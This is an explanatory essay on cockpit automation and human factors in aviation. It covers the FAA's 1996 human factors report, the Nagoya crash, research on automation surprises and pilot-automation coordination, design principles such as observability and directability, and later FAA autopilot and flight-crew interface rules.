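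The existing autopilot rule required a quick way to disconnect the autopilot and prohibited it from causing hazardous deviations in the flight path, assuming that pilots corrected them within a reasonable time. The Nagoya crash had shown that these requirements were not enough. The team wanted immediate guidance on conflicts between pilot and autopilot, followed by a new rule that also covered envelope protection and the number, complexity and display of modes.

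European regulators had contributed to the Nagoya problem. According to Learmount, they had required that force on the controls not disconnect the A300-600's autopilot during a go-around. They wanted to prevent accidental disconnection during automatic go-arounds in very low visibility. They dropped the requirement in March 1996 because of the accident findings.

**Human factors staff.** FAA test pilots assessed cockpits largely by their own judgment, and manufacturers complained that decisions depended on who made them. Test pilots also differ from typical airline pilots. The team wanted human factors specialists in the FAA's certification offices, with the same role in decisions as specialists in engines or structures.

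### How people received it

FAA Administrator David Hinson called it "imperative" to find better ways for crews to deal with changing cockpit technology. Learmount reported that Abbott and Slotte would lead a group to plan the work and the improvements would take five years or more. Victor Riley of Honeywell, which makes cockpit electronics, had wanted bolder changes. Before the report came out, FlightGlobal quoted him calling for "revolutionary, rather than evolutionary" improvement.

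Companies mostly complained to the team about too much FAA scrutiny, and said that existing rules already held back new technology. One applicant had abandoned a plan to use satellite navigation because it thought the FAA's conditions were unjustified and too expensive. The team agreed that the plan could have improved safety, and argued that better criteria would help companies as well as regulators.

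There was also a dispute about who should pay for changes. Manufacturers often paid for those the FAA ordered, which might discourage them from developing improvements voluntarily. Airlines often paid for those that were only recommended, and might decide not to buy them. The team suggested sharing the costs but did not work out how.

The team expected resistance for other reasons too, including limited resources, fear of lawsuits, defensiveness, and a tendency for each group to blame the others. It also listed common misconceptions about human factors work, including that anyone could do it because everyone is human, and that specialists could fix an interface after the design was finished.

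The team declined to rank its recommendations, partly because it feared that the FAA would carry out only those at the top. In January 1997, seven months after publication, the British government told Parliament that neither its own aviation authority nor the FAA had formally responded, according to Hansard (1997). The Flight Safety Foundation (2006) reported that the FAA and industry had begun a study to update the report. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) completed that study, which produced 29 findings and 18 recommendations.

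## Why treat pilot and automation as one system?

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, two of the FAA team's advisers, thought the trouble in automated cockpits lay in how pilots and automation worked together. Someone who examined only the machine or only the pilot would probably miss it.

In 1983, Woods and the psychologist Erik Hollnagel proposed studying people and their machines as a single unit, the joint cognitive system. They developed the idea further in books published in 2005 and 2006. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) included displays, alarms, procedures, paper notes and training in this unit, along with the pilots and the automation, because all of these affect what people notice and decide. The unit pursues goals and adapts to events, and researchers judge it by how well the whole performs.

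Mode errors show why it matters where we draw the system's boundary. A pilot makes a mode error by giving an input that would be right in one mode while the automation is in another, as the A320 crew near Strasbourg apparently did. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, point out that this error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently in different modes. An investigator who has to choose between pilot error and machine failure will leave out one of these causes.

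### Fitts's list and the case against substitution

The older method, the Fitts list, compares people with machines one ability at a time and gives each task to the better of the two. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that contained 11 such comparisons, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce:

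| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing large amounts of information and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning and computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
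| Exercising judgment | |

The list later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Fitts's group was more careful than the nickname suggests. They compared people with the machines of their day, warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and recognized that cost, training and keeping up skills might also matter. Machines have since overtaken people on some items in the left column, such as storing large amounts of information.

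Updating the list would not satisfy its main critics. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, objected to the assumption that a designer can move a task from a person to a machine and leave the rest of the work as it was. Automating a task changes the other tasks and creates new ones. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, uses a scheme by the engineer Thomas Sheridan to describe what a pilot does once the autopilot is flying. The pilot plans what the automation should do, instructs it, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. Each of these tasks allows errors that a pilot flying by hand cannot make, such as entering the right altitude but forgetting to engage the mode that uses it.

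Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose pilots flying by hand stray from their assigned altitude once in 1,000 flights, and an autopilot fails to hold the altitude it is given once in 100,000. Automation would make the error a hundred times rarer if pilots always set the autopilot correctly. If they set it wrongly once in 500 flights and notice three-quarters of those mistakes in time, about one flight in 2,000 will still stray, which is roughly a twofold improvement. If they notice only a quarter of the mistakes, the automated aircraft will stray more often than the pilots did by hand. The autopilot is equally reliable in both cases, so a designer cannot predict from its reliability alone which one to expect.

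*No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) compares playing a duet with playing solo. Duet partners may have the same sheet of music as a soloist, but they also have to coordinate with each other, and a musician can be good at playing the music but bad at coordinating, or the reverse.

Bainbridge had already objected that automation leaves people with an arbitrary set of leftover tasks. Dekker and Woods went further and rejected this way of dividing the work. They wanted designers to ask how people and automation could "get along together". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) offers a different criticism. It lists Fitts's main remedies as training, design and automation, and argues that his approach aimed to make people perform as reliably as the machines beside them.

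### The experiments on airline pilots

Earl Wiener had found that about 55 percent of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft still agreed that its automation sometimes surprised them, but his survey did not show how. To find out what confused pilots, Sarter and Woods asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe particular surprises, and 135 replied. Because the replies were voluntary, they are a better guide to the kinds of problems pilots had than to how common those problems were.

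Fifty-four reports concerned entries that the flight management system rejected, often because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software. Thirty-eight concerned the logic of the vertical navigation modes. In another 28, the automation had changed modes without the pilots commanding it at that moment.

Sarter and Woods then built these problems into a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty volunteer pilots flew it one at a time, each taking about an hour. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerized cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played both the other pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer took notes and introduced failures.

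Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine work such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. They did much worse when asked about unusual situations, such as how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle would push the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulled them back, so the pilot had to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots didn't mention disconnecting it. Three of them recognized the omission when asked directly. They knew the fact but had not applied it, a problem psychologists call inert knowledge.

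The pilots also had to explain how to leave approach mode after the autopilot had captured the radio beams to the runway, which they might need to do if a controller suddenly ordered a turn to avoid traffic. Three pilots knew all three ways, three knew two, and seven knew none. The other seven named some methods that would work and some that would not.

Later in the approach, the observer cut off the beam that marks the descent path, and the descent indicator and steering bars disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

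Line experience made a large difference on only three of the tasks. It did help pilots remember to engage a mode after entering a new target. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots.

This is good evidence that qualified pilots can fly an automated aircraft for a long time with serious gaps in their understanding of it. We can't infer much about how often those gaps cause harm, because the researchers deliberately filled an hour with situations that pilots rarely meet. Two of the most striking results also rest on what pilots said they would do. In a real rejected takeoff, a pilot might feel the levers move and hold them back, as some participants argued afterward. And the study had no comparison group of pilots in an older cockpit, so we don't know whether they would have understood their simpler equipment any better.

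The 737-300 was an early computerized design, and later aircraft might not have had the same problem. Woods and Sarter (1997), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, therefore collected reports of surprises from pilots of the A320, whose automation had more autonomy and authority. Sarter and Woods (2000), in a paper of the same title, then simulated a complete A320 flight. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and there seemed to be more opportunities for pilots to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. The researchers thought the A320's greater autonomy and more tightly coupled systems might be the reason.

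Olson describes a similar shift in automated cockpits generally. Pilots make fewer control movements, so they make fewer wrong ones, but they more often fail to act when they should. For example, some flight management computers delete all the altitude restrictions on a descent when the crew selects a different runway. Pilots don't expect this, so they often don't check for it.

### Three conditions for a surprise

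An automation surprise starts when pilots expect the automation to do something other than what it is set to do. Woods and Sarter concluded that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the pilots' mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

All three conditions can occur together in an ordinary climb on the 737-300. The pilot selects a rate of climb that is too steep for the available thrust, and the aircraft slows. When the speed leaves its permitted range, the automation switches by itself to a mode that protects it, and the rate of climb may change sharply. Eleven of the 20 pilots in the simulator study, including all six trainees, could not say that this would happen. In the cockpit, the mode change is shown only by an abbreviation on a display, and a pilot who misses it may find out too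 late if the ground or other traffic is close.

The conditions also reinforce one another. If pilots don't notice that the automation has changed modes, they cannot learn from the event, and the gap in their model remains. This may partly explain why experience helped so little in the simulator.

Billings had identified autonomy and opacity as properties of troublesome automation, and these correspond closely to independent action and weak feedback. A gap in the user's mental model is harder to attribute to the machine. A display that is adequate for a pilot who knows when to look at it can be useless to one who doesn't, so a designer cannot judge the display without knowing what the pilots know.

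Woods and Sarter inferred the three conditions from a pattern across surveys, simulations and incidents. The 737-300 experiment did not vary them one at a time, so it cannot show how much each contributes, or whether better feedback would be enough if the automation stayed as autonomous as before.

### How a small problem grows

Automation tends to need attention when pilots are already busy. Woods and Sarter explain this by what they call the escalation principle. As a situation becomes more unusual or moves faster, people have more to monitor, work out and communicate. Any work the automation requires therefore competes with the most urgent flying. Billings had noticed the same effect in climbs and descents near airports.

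Escalation can lead to what Woods and colleagues called a "going sour" accident, which they first described from operating-room incidents. It starts with a minor event from which people could easily recover. The people and the automation together then turn it into a serious one through a series of small errors and misunderstandings. Afterward, reviewers point out that all the necessary information was available and wonder how the crew missed it.

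One incident from the 737-300 survey followed this course but ended without an accident:

1. A controller told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They did so, but left the old cruising altitude in the flight management computer. Nothing happened at the time.
2. The aircraft reached the point where the computer should have started the descent. The autopilot, autothrottle and vertical navigation were all on, but the aircraft stayed level.
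3. While the pilots tried to find out why, they flew past the descent point and their speed fell from 280 to 190 knots.
4. They worked out the cause and started the descent. The computer was now well above its planned path and descended at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to it.
5. The speed rose to the aircraft's maximum limit, and the steep descent set off an air traffic control alert.

The loss of speed suggests that the autothrottle had reduced thrust for a descent that the autopilot had not begun. If so, the pilots had two problems, and the speed problem became more urgent the longer they spent on the computer. They might have avoided the trouble at several points, for example by updating the altitude, noticing the falling speed sooner, or descending in a simpler mode. A tired crew, or one with less height to spare, might not have recovered.

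Woods and Sarter thought such accidents were rare because several things have to go wrong together and skilled people usually interrupt the sequence. They worried that these accidents made up a significant part of aviation's remaining risk, but they gave no figure and said that only future events would show whether that part was growing. They also warned against treating each case as an isolated glitch. Reminding pilots to update the cruising altitude would probably help, but the next sequence might start from a different entry.

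### From command to coordination

Billings's central concern was command, while Sarter and Woods focused on coordination. The three wrote a 1997 handbook chapter on automation surprises together, but this difference in emphasis leads to different judgments of some designs.

A pilot who can disconnect the automation at any time but cannot otherwise influence how it solves a problem has the final word, as Billings's axiom requires. Woods and Sarter considered this a poor arrangement because either the automation does the whole job without using what the pilot knows, or the pilot takes over the whole job in a worsening situation without the automation's help. They wanted pilots to be able to see what the automation was doing (observability) and redirect part of it (directability). The King Air crew who left Garmin's Autoland on in 2025 faced the all-or-nothing choice that Woods and Sarter had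 criticized.

The two approaches also treat responsibility differently. Billings argued that the pilot should be in command because the pilot is responsible. Woods and Sarter argued that replacing "pilot error" with "designer error" achieves nothing, because an accident has several contributors, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Looking for all of them is a sensible way to find improvements, but a joint system cannot hold a license or appear in court, so somebody still has to decide which person is responsible for what.

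Good coordination does not settle who should prevail when a pilot and the automation disagree and there is no time to resolve the disagreement. Designers need a rule for that case, and Billings's axiom provides one. The work on coordination is better read as an account of what pilots need to exercise command than as a replacement for command.

### Is the framework testable?

One objection is that the framework can explain any outcome. Its proponents can attribute a crash to a breakdown in coordination and a safe landing to the crew's expertise in making up for clumsy design. Woods and Sarter do say that this expertise is why poor designs have so few bad consequences, and a claim that broad is compatible with any accident record.

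The framework's narrower predictions can fail, however. Experienced pilots might have answered the autothrottle questions correctly, and they did turn out to be competent at routine tasks. The A320's different design might have ended surprises. But the actual results do not decide between the framework and its rivals, because someone who preferred Fitts's list could accept all of them and conclude that pilots need more training, or that designers should automate the remaining tasks too.

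De Winter and Dodou defend the list on scientific grounds, arguing that it is simple and general and captures the most important regularity in automation, which is that people automate what machines do better. They found that more elaborate allocation methods tended to apply only to particular situations, and that researchers had evaluated many of them only in laboratories. This is a fair defense of the list as a description of what gets automated, which is how they treat it, rather than as a guide for engineers. A designer needs to know whether the cockpit will work once the automation is in it, and Dekker and Woods were right that designers cannot learn this from the list. But Dekker and Woods went too far in dismissing the question of who does what. Someone still has to decide which tasks the machine will perform, and that decision depends partly on its error rate on those tasks, as in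 the altitude example.

Measurement is a problem for both sides. Coordination has no single accepted measure, although researchers can record whether pilots notice a mode change, how long they take and whether they intervene in time. Sarter and Woods's result would have been more useful if they had precisely timed how long their pilots took to notice the missing descent beam. Models that rank automation by level, from manual to fully automatic, are easier to state but have not clearly done better. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often differ from what happens in practice.

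The hardest problem for a regulator is turning coordination into a requirement. An inspector can check whether 15 kilograms of force disconnects an autopilot, but not whether the autopilot is a "team player". Woods and Sarter proposed, more specifically, that automation should alert the crew when it is having trouble, nearing the limit of its authority, or competing with a pilot for a control surface. The last of these alerts would have directly addressed the conflict at Nagoya.

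Woods and Sarter admitted that "trouble" or an "extreme" action would be hard to define for every situation, since simple thresholds often trigger an alarm too early or too late. They also thought that a sound whenever the trim moved, similar to the signal the NTSB had requested after Nagoya, might give pilots too much information. An inspector could check for such a signal in a few minutes, but crews might learn to ignore it. The alerts Woods and Sarter wanted might work better, but manufacturers would have to build prototypes and test them with crews in realistic flights before a regulator could define a passing result.

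## What do observability and directability require?

Inspectors cannot test a cockpit for "team play", but Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, identified two properties that are easier to look for, observability and directability. Observability means people can see what the automation is doing and will do next, relative to the state of the process. Directability means they can redirect it smoothly when they see a need to intervene. Christoffersen and Woods wanted designers to build in both from the beginning.

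### Why more data and an off switch are not enough

Suppose an airliner is 12,000 feet above its destination with 40 nautical miles to fly. On a standard 3-degree path it would lose about 318 feet per mile, so it is at roughly the right height. A controller then assigns a different runway, which cuts the distance to 30 miles. The aircraft should now be at about 9,500 feet, so it is about 2,500 feet too high.

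The pilots can work this out from the ordinary instruments, but they have to do the arithmetic while talking to the controller and reprogramming the computer. A display that reads "2,500 feet high" relates the aircraft's height to the task. The pilots also need to know how the automation will respond. The aircraft might descend steeply toward the path and gain speed, or hold its speed and stay high. Extra figures for wind, fuel and thrust would not show which, and might make the answer harder to find.

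Directability also requires that pilots be able to change a single target, for example to ignore one altitude restriction or delay slowing down, while leaving the rest of the plan in place. An off switch is not enough because it leaves them with the all-or-nothing choice that Woods and Sarter criticized.

Observability and directability are each of limited use without the other. Pilots who see a problem coming still need a way to correct it, and pilots who intervene without seeing what the automation is doing can make things worse, as the first officer did at Nagoya.

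### Why more capable machines need more of both

Johnson and Vera argue that a more capable machine usually needs better ways of working with people. They point out that pilots typically train longer to qualify on more advanced airliners, and that the US Department of Defense found its investments in autonomy had raised operating costs. Robot vacuum cleaners followed the same pattern. The first Roomba bumped around a room at random. A later model planned its route, and its maker added maps of what it had cleaned and a way to schedule its work.

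This is probably because more capable machines take on longer tasks that involve more choices. An autopilot holding an altitude has one target, which pilots can check on the altimeter. A flight management system planning a descent chooses where to start down, how fast to fly and how to meet each restriction. Pilots might need to know about or change any of these choices. They may also have gone longer without touching the controls by the time they learn of one.

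The argument does not apply to machines such as engine controllers, which do their work without the pilot. The need for observability and directability seems to depend on how closely the pilot's work is connected to the machine's. A more capable machine often, but not necessarily, makes that connection closer.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that "autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. They apply this distinction to the popular ten-level scale of automation, which runs from fully manual to fully autonomous. In the middle of the scale, a computer may be able to do the whole task but act only when a person asks and approves, which makes it fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed. Designers can therefore make automation more self-sufficient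 without making it harder to direct.

### The ten challenges

In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein, Woods and colleagues set out ten challenges for making automation a team player. They started from human teamwork, in which people enter a "basic compact", a usually unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. People must also be able to predict and redirect one another, and they need common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge and assumptions they share.

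The challenges fall into four groups, and aviation has examples of each:

- **Keeping the compact** (challenge 1). Automation should give notice when it can no longer do its part. The faulty autopilot on the Evergreen 747 in 1991 gave none while the aircraft slowly rolled past 90 degrees.
- **Making intentions clear in both directions** (2, 3, 5 and 6). Automation needs an adequate model of what people are trying to do, predictable behavior, a clear display of its status and intentions, and the ability to interpret people's signals. At Nagoya, the first officer's long push on the wheel was a strong signal that he wanted to descend, but the autopilot kept trimming the aircraft to climb.
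- **Changing the plan together** (4, 7 and 8). Automation should be directable, allow people to negotiate its goals, and support planning as a joint activity. Billings's data link procedure did this by letting pilots answer a proposed route with a request for a higher altitude.
- **Sparing people's attention and effort** (9 and 10). Automation should direct attention to what matters and keep the work of coordination low. A flight computer that needs reprogramming close to the ground fails on both counts.

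Klein's group did not think any existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the basic compact. They also saw that the ten challenges can conflict. For example, automation that adapts to its operator's style may become less predictable, a trade-off Billings had already identified. The challenges also do not specify what a particular display should show.

### Coactive design

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) tried to turn these ideas into an engineering method. They added predictability to observability and directability, calling a machine predictable if people can reasonably rely on its actions when planning their own. Christoffersen and Woods had included the machine's next action under observability, but separating predictability from observability is useful in practice because a display can show the current mode clearly and still leave pilots unable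 to say what the aircraft will do at the next waypoint.

The machine may also need to observe, predict and direct the person. Designers should aim for enough observability, predictability and directability to support the work, because too much information can be as harmful as too little. *Coactive Design* defines "interdependence" as the relationships that people and machines use to manage their reliance on each other. Some of this reliance is required because one party cannot do the task alone, while some is optional, such as relying on a warning or progress report to make the work more dependable.

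The method's main tool is an interdependence analysis table. Designers break a task into steps and list what each step requires. They choose who will perform each step and rate that performer as able, not fully reliable, only partly able or unable. They then rate how much the other party could help and work out what each party would have to see, predict or change to make that help possible.

Here is a small version for the late runway change, with the automation as performer and the pilots in support. The ratings are illustrative.

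| Step | Automation | Pilots' help | What the cockpit needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the spoken instruction | Unable | Required | **Directability:** a quick way to enter the new runway |
| Build the new route | Able, but may delete altitude restrictions | Improves reliability | **Observability:** old and new routes together, with deleted restrictions marked |
| Judge whether the aircraft can get down in time | Not fully reliable, since winds may differ from the forecast | Improves reliability | **Predictability:** planned speeds, and the point where the aircraft will rejoin its path |
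| Accept or refuse the runway | Not permitted | Required | **Directability:** a way to try a longer route before accepting |
| Fly the new path | Able within limits | Improves reliability | **Observability:** early notice that the aircraft is falling behind the plan; **directability:** a way to change speed without losing the route |

The third row matters most. Losing 12,000 feet in 30 miles means descending 400 feet per mile, a path of about 3.8 degrees, and jets are hard to slow on a descent that steep. If the display shows that the aircraft will still be high and fast near the runway, the pilots can refuse the change or ask for more distance while they have time.

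The method also asks designers to try other divisions of the work. If the pilots perform the task, they might set a heading and rate of descent with the knobs while the computer shows their position relative to the new path. A cockpit that supports both arrangements lets the crew switch when programming takes too long. But each remedy can create new needs, as when a blind person who gets a guide dog for navigation then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a preview of the descent helps only if a pilot has time to read it.

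### A robot and a hose

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA. Twenty-six teams from eight countries operated a simulated humanoid robot over a slow connection. The robot had to cross rough ground, drive a vehicle, and connect a hose and open a valve. Johnson's team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up.

The hose task shows why observability alone was not enough. The team first recorded a successful grasp as a script for the robot to replay. This often failed because neither the robot nor the operator could check the grip. The team then let the operator step through the script and see each action in advance. That helped, but the operator still had to abandon the script after any failure. Finally, the team let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

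In the five hose runs of the contest, the operator used 50 scripts and intervened in half of them. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered from every failure. The operator gave 99 percent of arm commands by moving a virtual arm that turned red if the real one could not reach the chosen position. For the other 1 percent, the operator controlled individual joints directly. Without that option, the team would have failed three of the five runs, yet a designer who judged controls by how often they were used might have removed it.

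The win is limited evidence for the method because the teams also differed in their programmers, operators and how well their robots walked. The account of the scripts is more informative because the team changed one arrangement step by step and saw what went wrong each time. Aviation researchers have since taken up the three properties, which appear together in *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023).

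### When consent fails

The runway table relies on pilots to catch a bad plan before they accept it. Billings had preferred management by consent for the same reason, though he worried that pilots would agree without much thought. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots could give informed consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each responded to air traffic control clearances during eight simulated descents, all of which contained a conflict. In some descents the clearance itself had incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried out a sound clearance inappropriately.

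Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially when short of time. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the clearance, particularly when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback and the difficulty of working out what the system would do.

Inattention is therefore only part of the problem. Pilots have no particular reason to look for a change they did not ask for, such as the deleted altitude restrictions in the runway example. A second confirmation request would not help unless it showed everything about to happen. We cannot infer from the study how often consent fails in service, since it used planted conflicts of a kind that real descents rarely contain. But it undermines the assumption that a pilot who pressed "accept" understood the plan. Olson and Sarter saw the same risk in future data link systems.

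### How a computer's suggestion takes hold

Pilots can also make mistakes when they examine a plan carefully. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots four problems in rerouting a flight around storms. Ten pilots sketched their own routes, and the computer calculated the fuel, times and altitudes. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also proposed a route as soon as each problem appeared.

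The researchers chose the third problem because the computer handled it badly. The computer treated weather forecasts as certain, so it proposed a route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together. One of the ten sketchers chose this route, compared with three of the pilots who could request a proposal and four of those who got one automatically.

The groups were so small that the difference between one and four is weak evidence. If the designs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30 percent of the time. The first problem gives stronger evidence of the computer's influence. In each group with computer-generated routes, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, while only two of the ten sketchers chose the same route. Most sketchers stayed farther from the storm. All these routes were reasonable, so the influence did no harm there.

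The pilots who accepted the bad proposal did more than trust the computer. Of the ten pilots who were given it automatically, nine explored more than one general direction around the storms in detail, compared with five of the pilots who sketched routes. Several pilots drew a safer western route but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence near its end, then went back to the computer's plan. Sketching seems to have helped in the first problem because pilots had to choose each leg on an enlarged map. They saw how close one leg came to the storm and considered that the forecast might be wrong.

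But sketching had drawbacks. In the second problem, four of the ten sketchers flew south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 percent more fuel than going north. Three sketchers had not looked at the wind map. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with computer-generated routes went north. In the third problem, one sketcher went so far around the storms that he used 24 percent more fuel than on the sensible western route. Another chose the dangerous eastern route without any suggestion from the computer.

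Billings's rule of thumb about keeping the human in the loop therefore does not settle how to design a planning aid. Layton and colleagues suggested having the computer find the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They also suggested a warning when a route passed close to a developing storm. They had not tested either idea. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, reported on 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots, and concluded that an early suggestion can affect both how people understand the situation and which answer they choose.

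### Directing automation by calling plays

In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007), Miller and Parasuraman proposed that people direct automation much as a sports captain calls a play the whole team knows, without telling each player where to run. The person and the machine share a model that breaks each task into smaller ones, so the person can delegate a whole task or specify some of its parts. The paper describes a prototype for planning drone missions.

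In an airliner, a "divert" play might select an airport, plan the route and prepare the descent. The pilot could call the whole play, or choose the airport and leave the rest to the computer. This is a promising form of directability because the pilot can decide how much to specify each time. It should also make the automation more predictable, since the pilot already knows roughly what the play involves.

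*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) tested a simple delegation interface in three experiments. People supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They could call automated plays, direct robots point by point, or do both. The flexible interface improved performance, but the researchers called this initial evidence, and an airline emergency is very different from a game. How well a play works also depends on how well it fits the situation, so people still need direct control for cases the playbook does not cover.

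NASA researchers added plays to an experimental ground station for monitoring airliners. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* compared the station with and without its teaming features, in scenarios that lasted about 50 minutes and involved about 40 aircraft and six unusual events. Participants preferred the version with the features and thought it helped them keep up with important issues better. Their preference is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish that the features improved their decisions. Layton's pilots also liked their planning tool, including the version that led four of them toward the thunderstorms.

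### Tool or teammate?

Much of this research describes automation as a teammate. In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station*, the aim is to work with automation as a team member rather than simply use it as a tool. Critics such as the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman think tools under human control are the better model. In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) treat supervision and teaming as the two main approaches to controlling AI.

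The best argument for calling automation a "teammate" is that the word draws designers' attention to work they might otherwise leave to the pilot. We expect colleagues, but not tools, to warn us of trouble, so a designer who thinks of cockpit automation as a tool may forget to make it show the pilot what it is doing.

Calling a machine a teammate can also mislead. A human teammate can understand an unfamiliar request, notice that a colleague is confused and take responsibility for a mistake. Pilots who expect these abilities from a machine will predict its behavior badly. Johnson and Vera, who favor teaming, wrote in 2019 that dogs were better teammates than the most sophisticated technology in use. Billings and Woods thought that people and machines differed so much in their ability to coordinate that designing human-machine teams would always be difficult.

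None of the experiments above tested the label. They compared displays, suggestions and controls, and most of their lessons apply under either name. A good tool should also show its next action, warn of its limits and let the pilot change one step of a plan. But at least three design choices do depend on the answer:

- **Whether the machine may direct the pilot.** Directability in both directions could mean that automation reassigns a busy pilot's tasks. A tool would offer to take a task and wait for an answer.
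- **Whether it should act on guesses about what the pilot wants.** A teammate would be expected to adjust to a pilot's apparent intentions. A tool would do what the pilot had set, which is less helpful when the setting is wrong but easier to predict.
- **Whether it can count as a member of the crew.** NASA developed its ground station for flights with fewer pilots. If automation is a teammate, it may seem able to fill the second pilot's seat. If it is a tool, one pilot with excellent automation is still one pilot.

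The tool model is safer for airliners on the first and last of these choices. The pilot remains legally responsible, and the study for EASA found no proven substitute for a second pilot's monitoring. The choice about intentions is harder. After the Nagoya crash, the NTSB wanted autopilots to disconnect when a pilot pushes hard against them, which requires no general theory of what pilots want. Pilots can learn a fixed rule like this in advance, so the automation stays predictable while providing some of the benefit of a teammate.

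## How far did rules and manufacturers adopt the principles?

The FAA did not act on the NTSB's request about autopilot override until 2006, twelve years after the Nagoya crash. Its rule was looser than the NTSB had wanted and covered only new designs and some modified ones. Several of Billings's principles and the 1996 team's recommendations also became rules late and in general terms, and most of the aircraft that had prompted them were exempt.

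The FAA's design rules for airliners are in Part 25 of its regulations. A manufacturer must meet them to get a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. European regulators have a parallel set of rules, and they and the FAA try to keep the two sets similar. The FAA also issues advisory circulars, which describe an acceptable way to comply but are not binding.

### The autopilot rule

The FAA (1997) asked an advisory group to revise the autopilot rule, section 25.1329, a year after the human factors team's report recommended this. The FAA published a proposal, *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), and issued the final rule in April 2006. Lacagnina (2006) reported that the new text replaced standards from 1964. EASA (2006) proposed a matching change for Europe and also cited the 1996 report.

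In the eCFR's current *Flight guidance system*, the clause most relevant to the Nagoya accident states that the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls. Pilots must also be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force while the autothrottle is on, and the autothrottle must not create a hazard when they do. Other clauses address problems the 1996 team had found. For example, the cockpit must show the current mode, any armed mode and any automatic change of mode, and the position of a selector switch does not count as an indication.

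The override clause specifies a result and lets the manufacturer choose the mechanism. An autopilot could disconnect under force, or it could stay engaged but stop trimming. The result matters more than the mechanism because an autopilot that disconnects suddenly while a pilot is pulling on the controls might satisfy a simple disconnect rule and still hurt people. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (Federal Register, 2006) illustrates the problem with an accident. In July 1996, an American Airlines MD-11 was descending on autopilot when the captain told the first officer to slow the descent. The aircraft pitched abruptly, reaching 2.3 *g*, and four people were injured. The NTSB asked for new autopilots that prevent upsets when pilots make manual inputs.

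Inspectors can test this clause fairly directly, by pushing against the autopilot in each mode and watching what the stabilizer does. But it applies only while the crew is using force, and on Scandinavian 751 the thrust lever crept forward after the captain had let go. It also names only the autopilot and autothrottle. The FAA's guidance, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), extends to their interactions with trim functions, but MCAS was a trim function that worked with the autopilot off.

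The rule also excludes flight planning and flight path construction, which the flight management system handles. It therefore doesn't cover much of the logic behind the vertical navigation surprises that pilots reported to the 1996 team.

### "Predictable and unambiguous"

Section 25.1302 comes closest to turning Billings's principles into law, and it does cover flight management systems. The eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* gives four main requirements:

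- The crew must have the controls and information they need for their tasks.
- Both must be clear and usable, and must make the crew aware of the effects of their actions if safety depends on it.
- Equipment behavior that matters to the crew's work must be "predictable and unambiguous", and must let them intervene in a way that suits the task.
- As far as practicable, equipment must help the crew manage the errors that one can reasonably expect in service. This excludes poor manual flying, recklessness and sabotage.

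An advisory group recommended such a rule in June 2004, and Europe adopted it in 2006. The FAA proposed it in 2011 and issued it in May 2013, 17 years after its own team asked for designs to be checked for likely errors.

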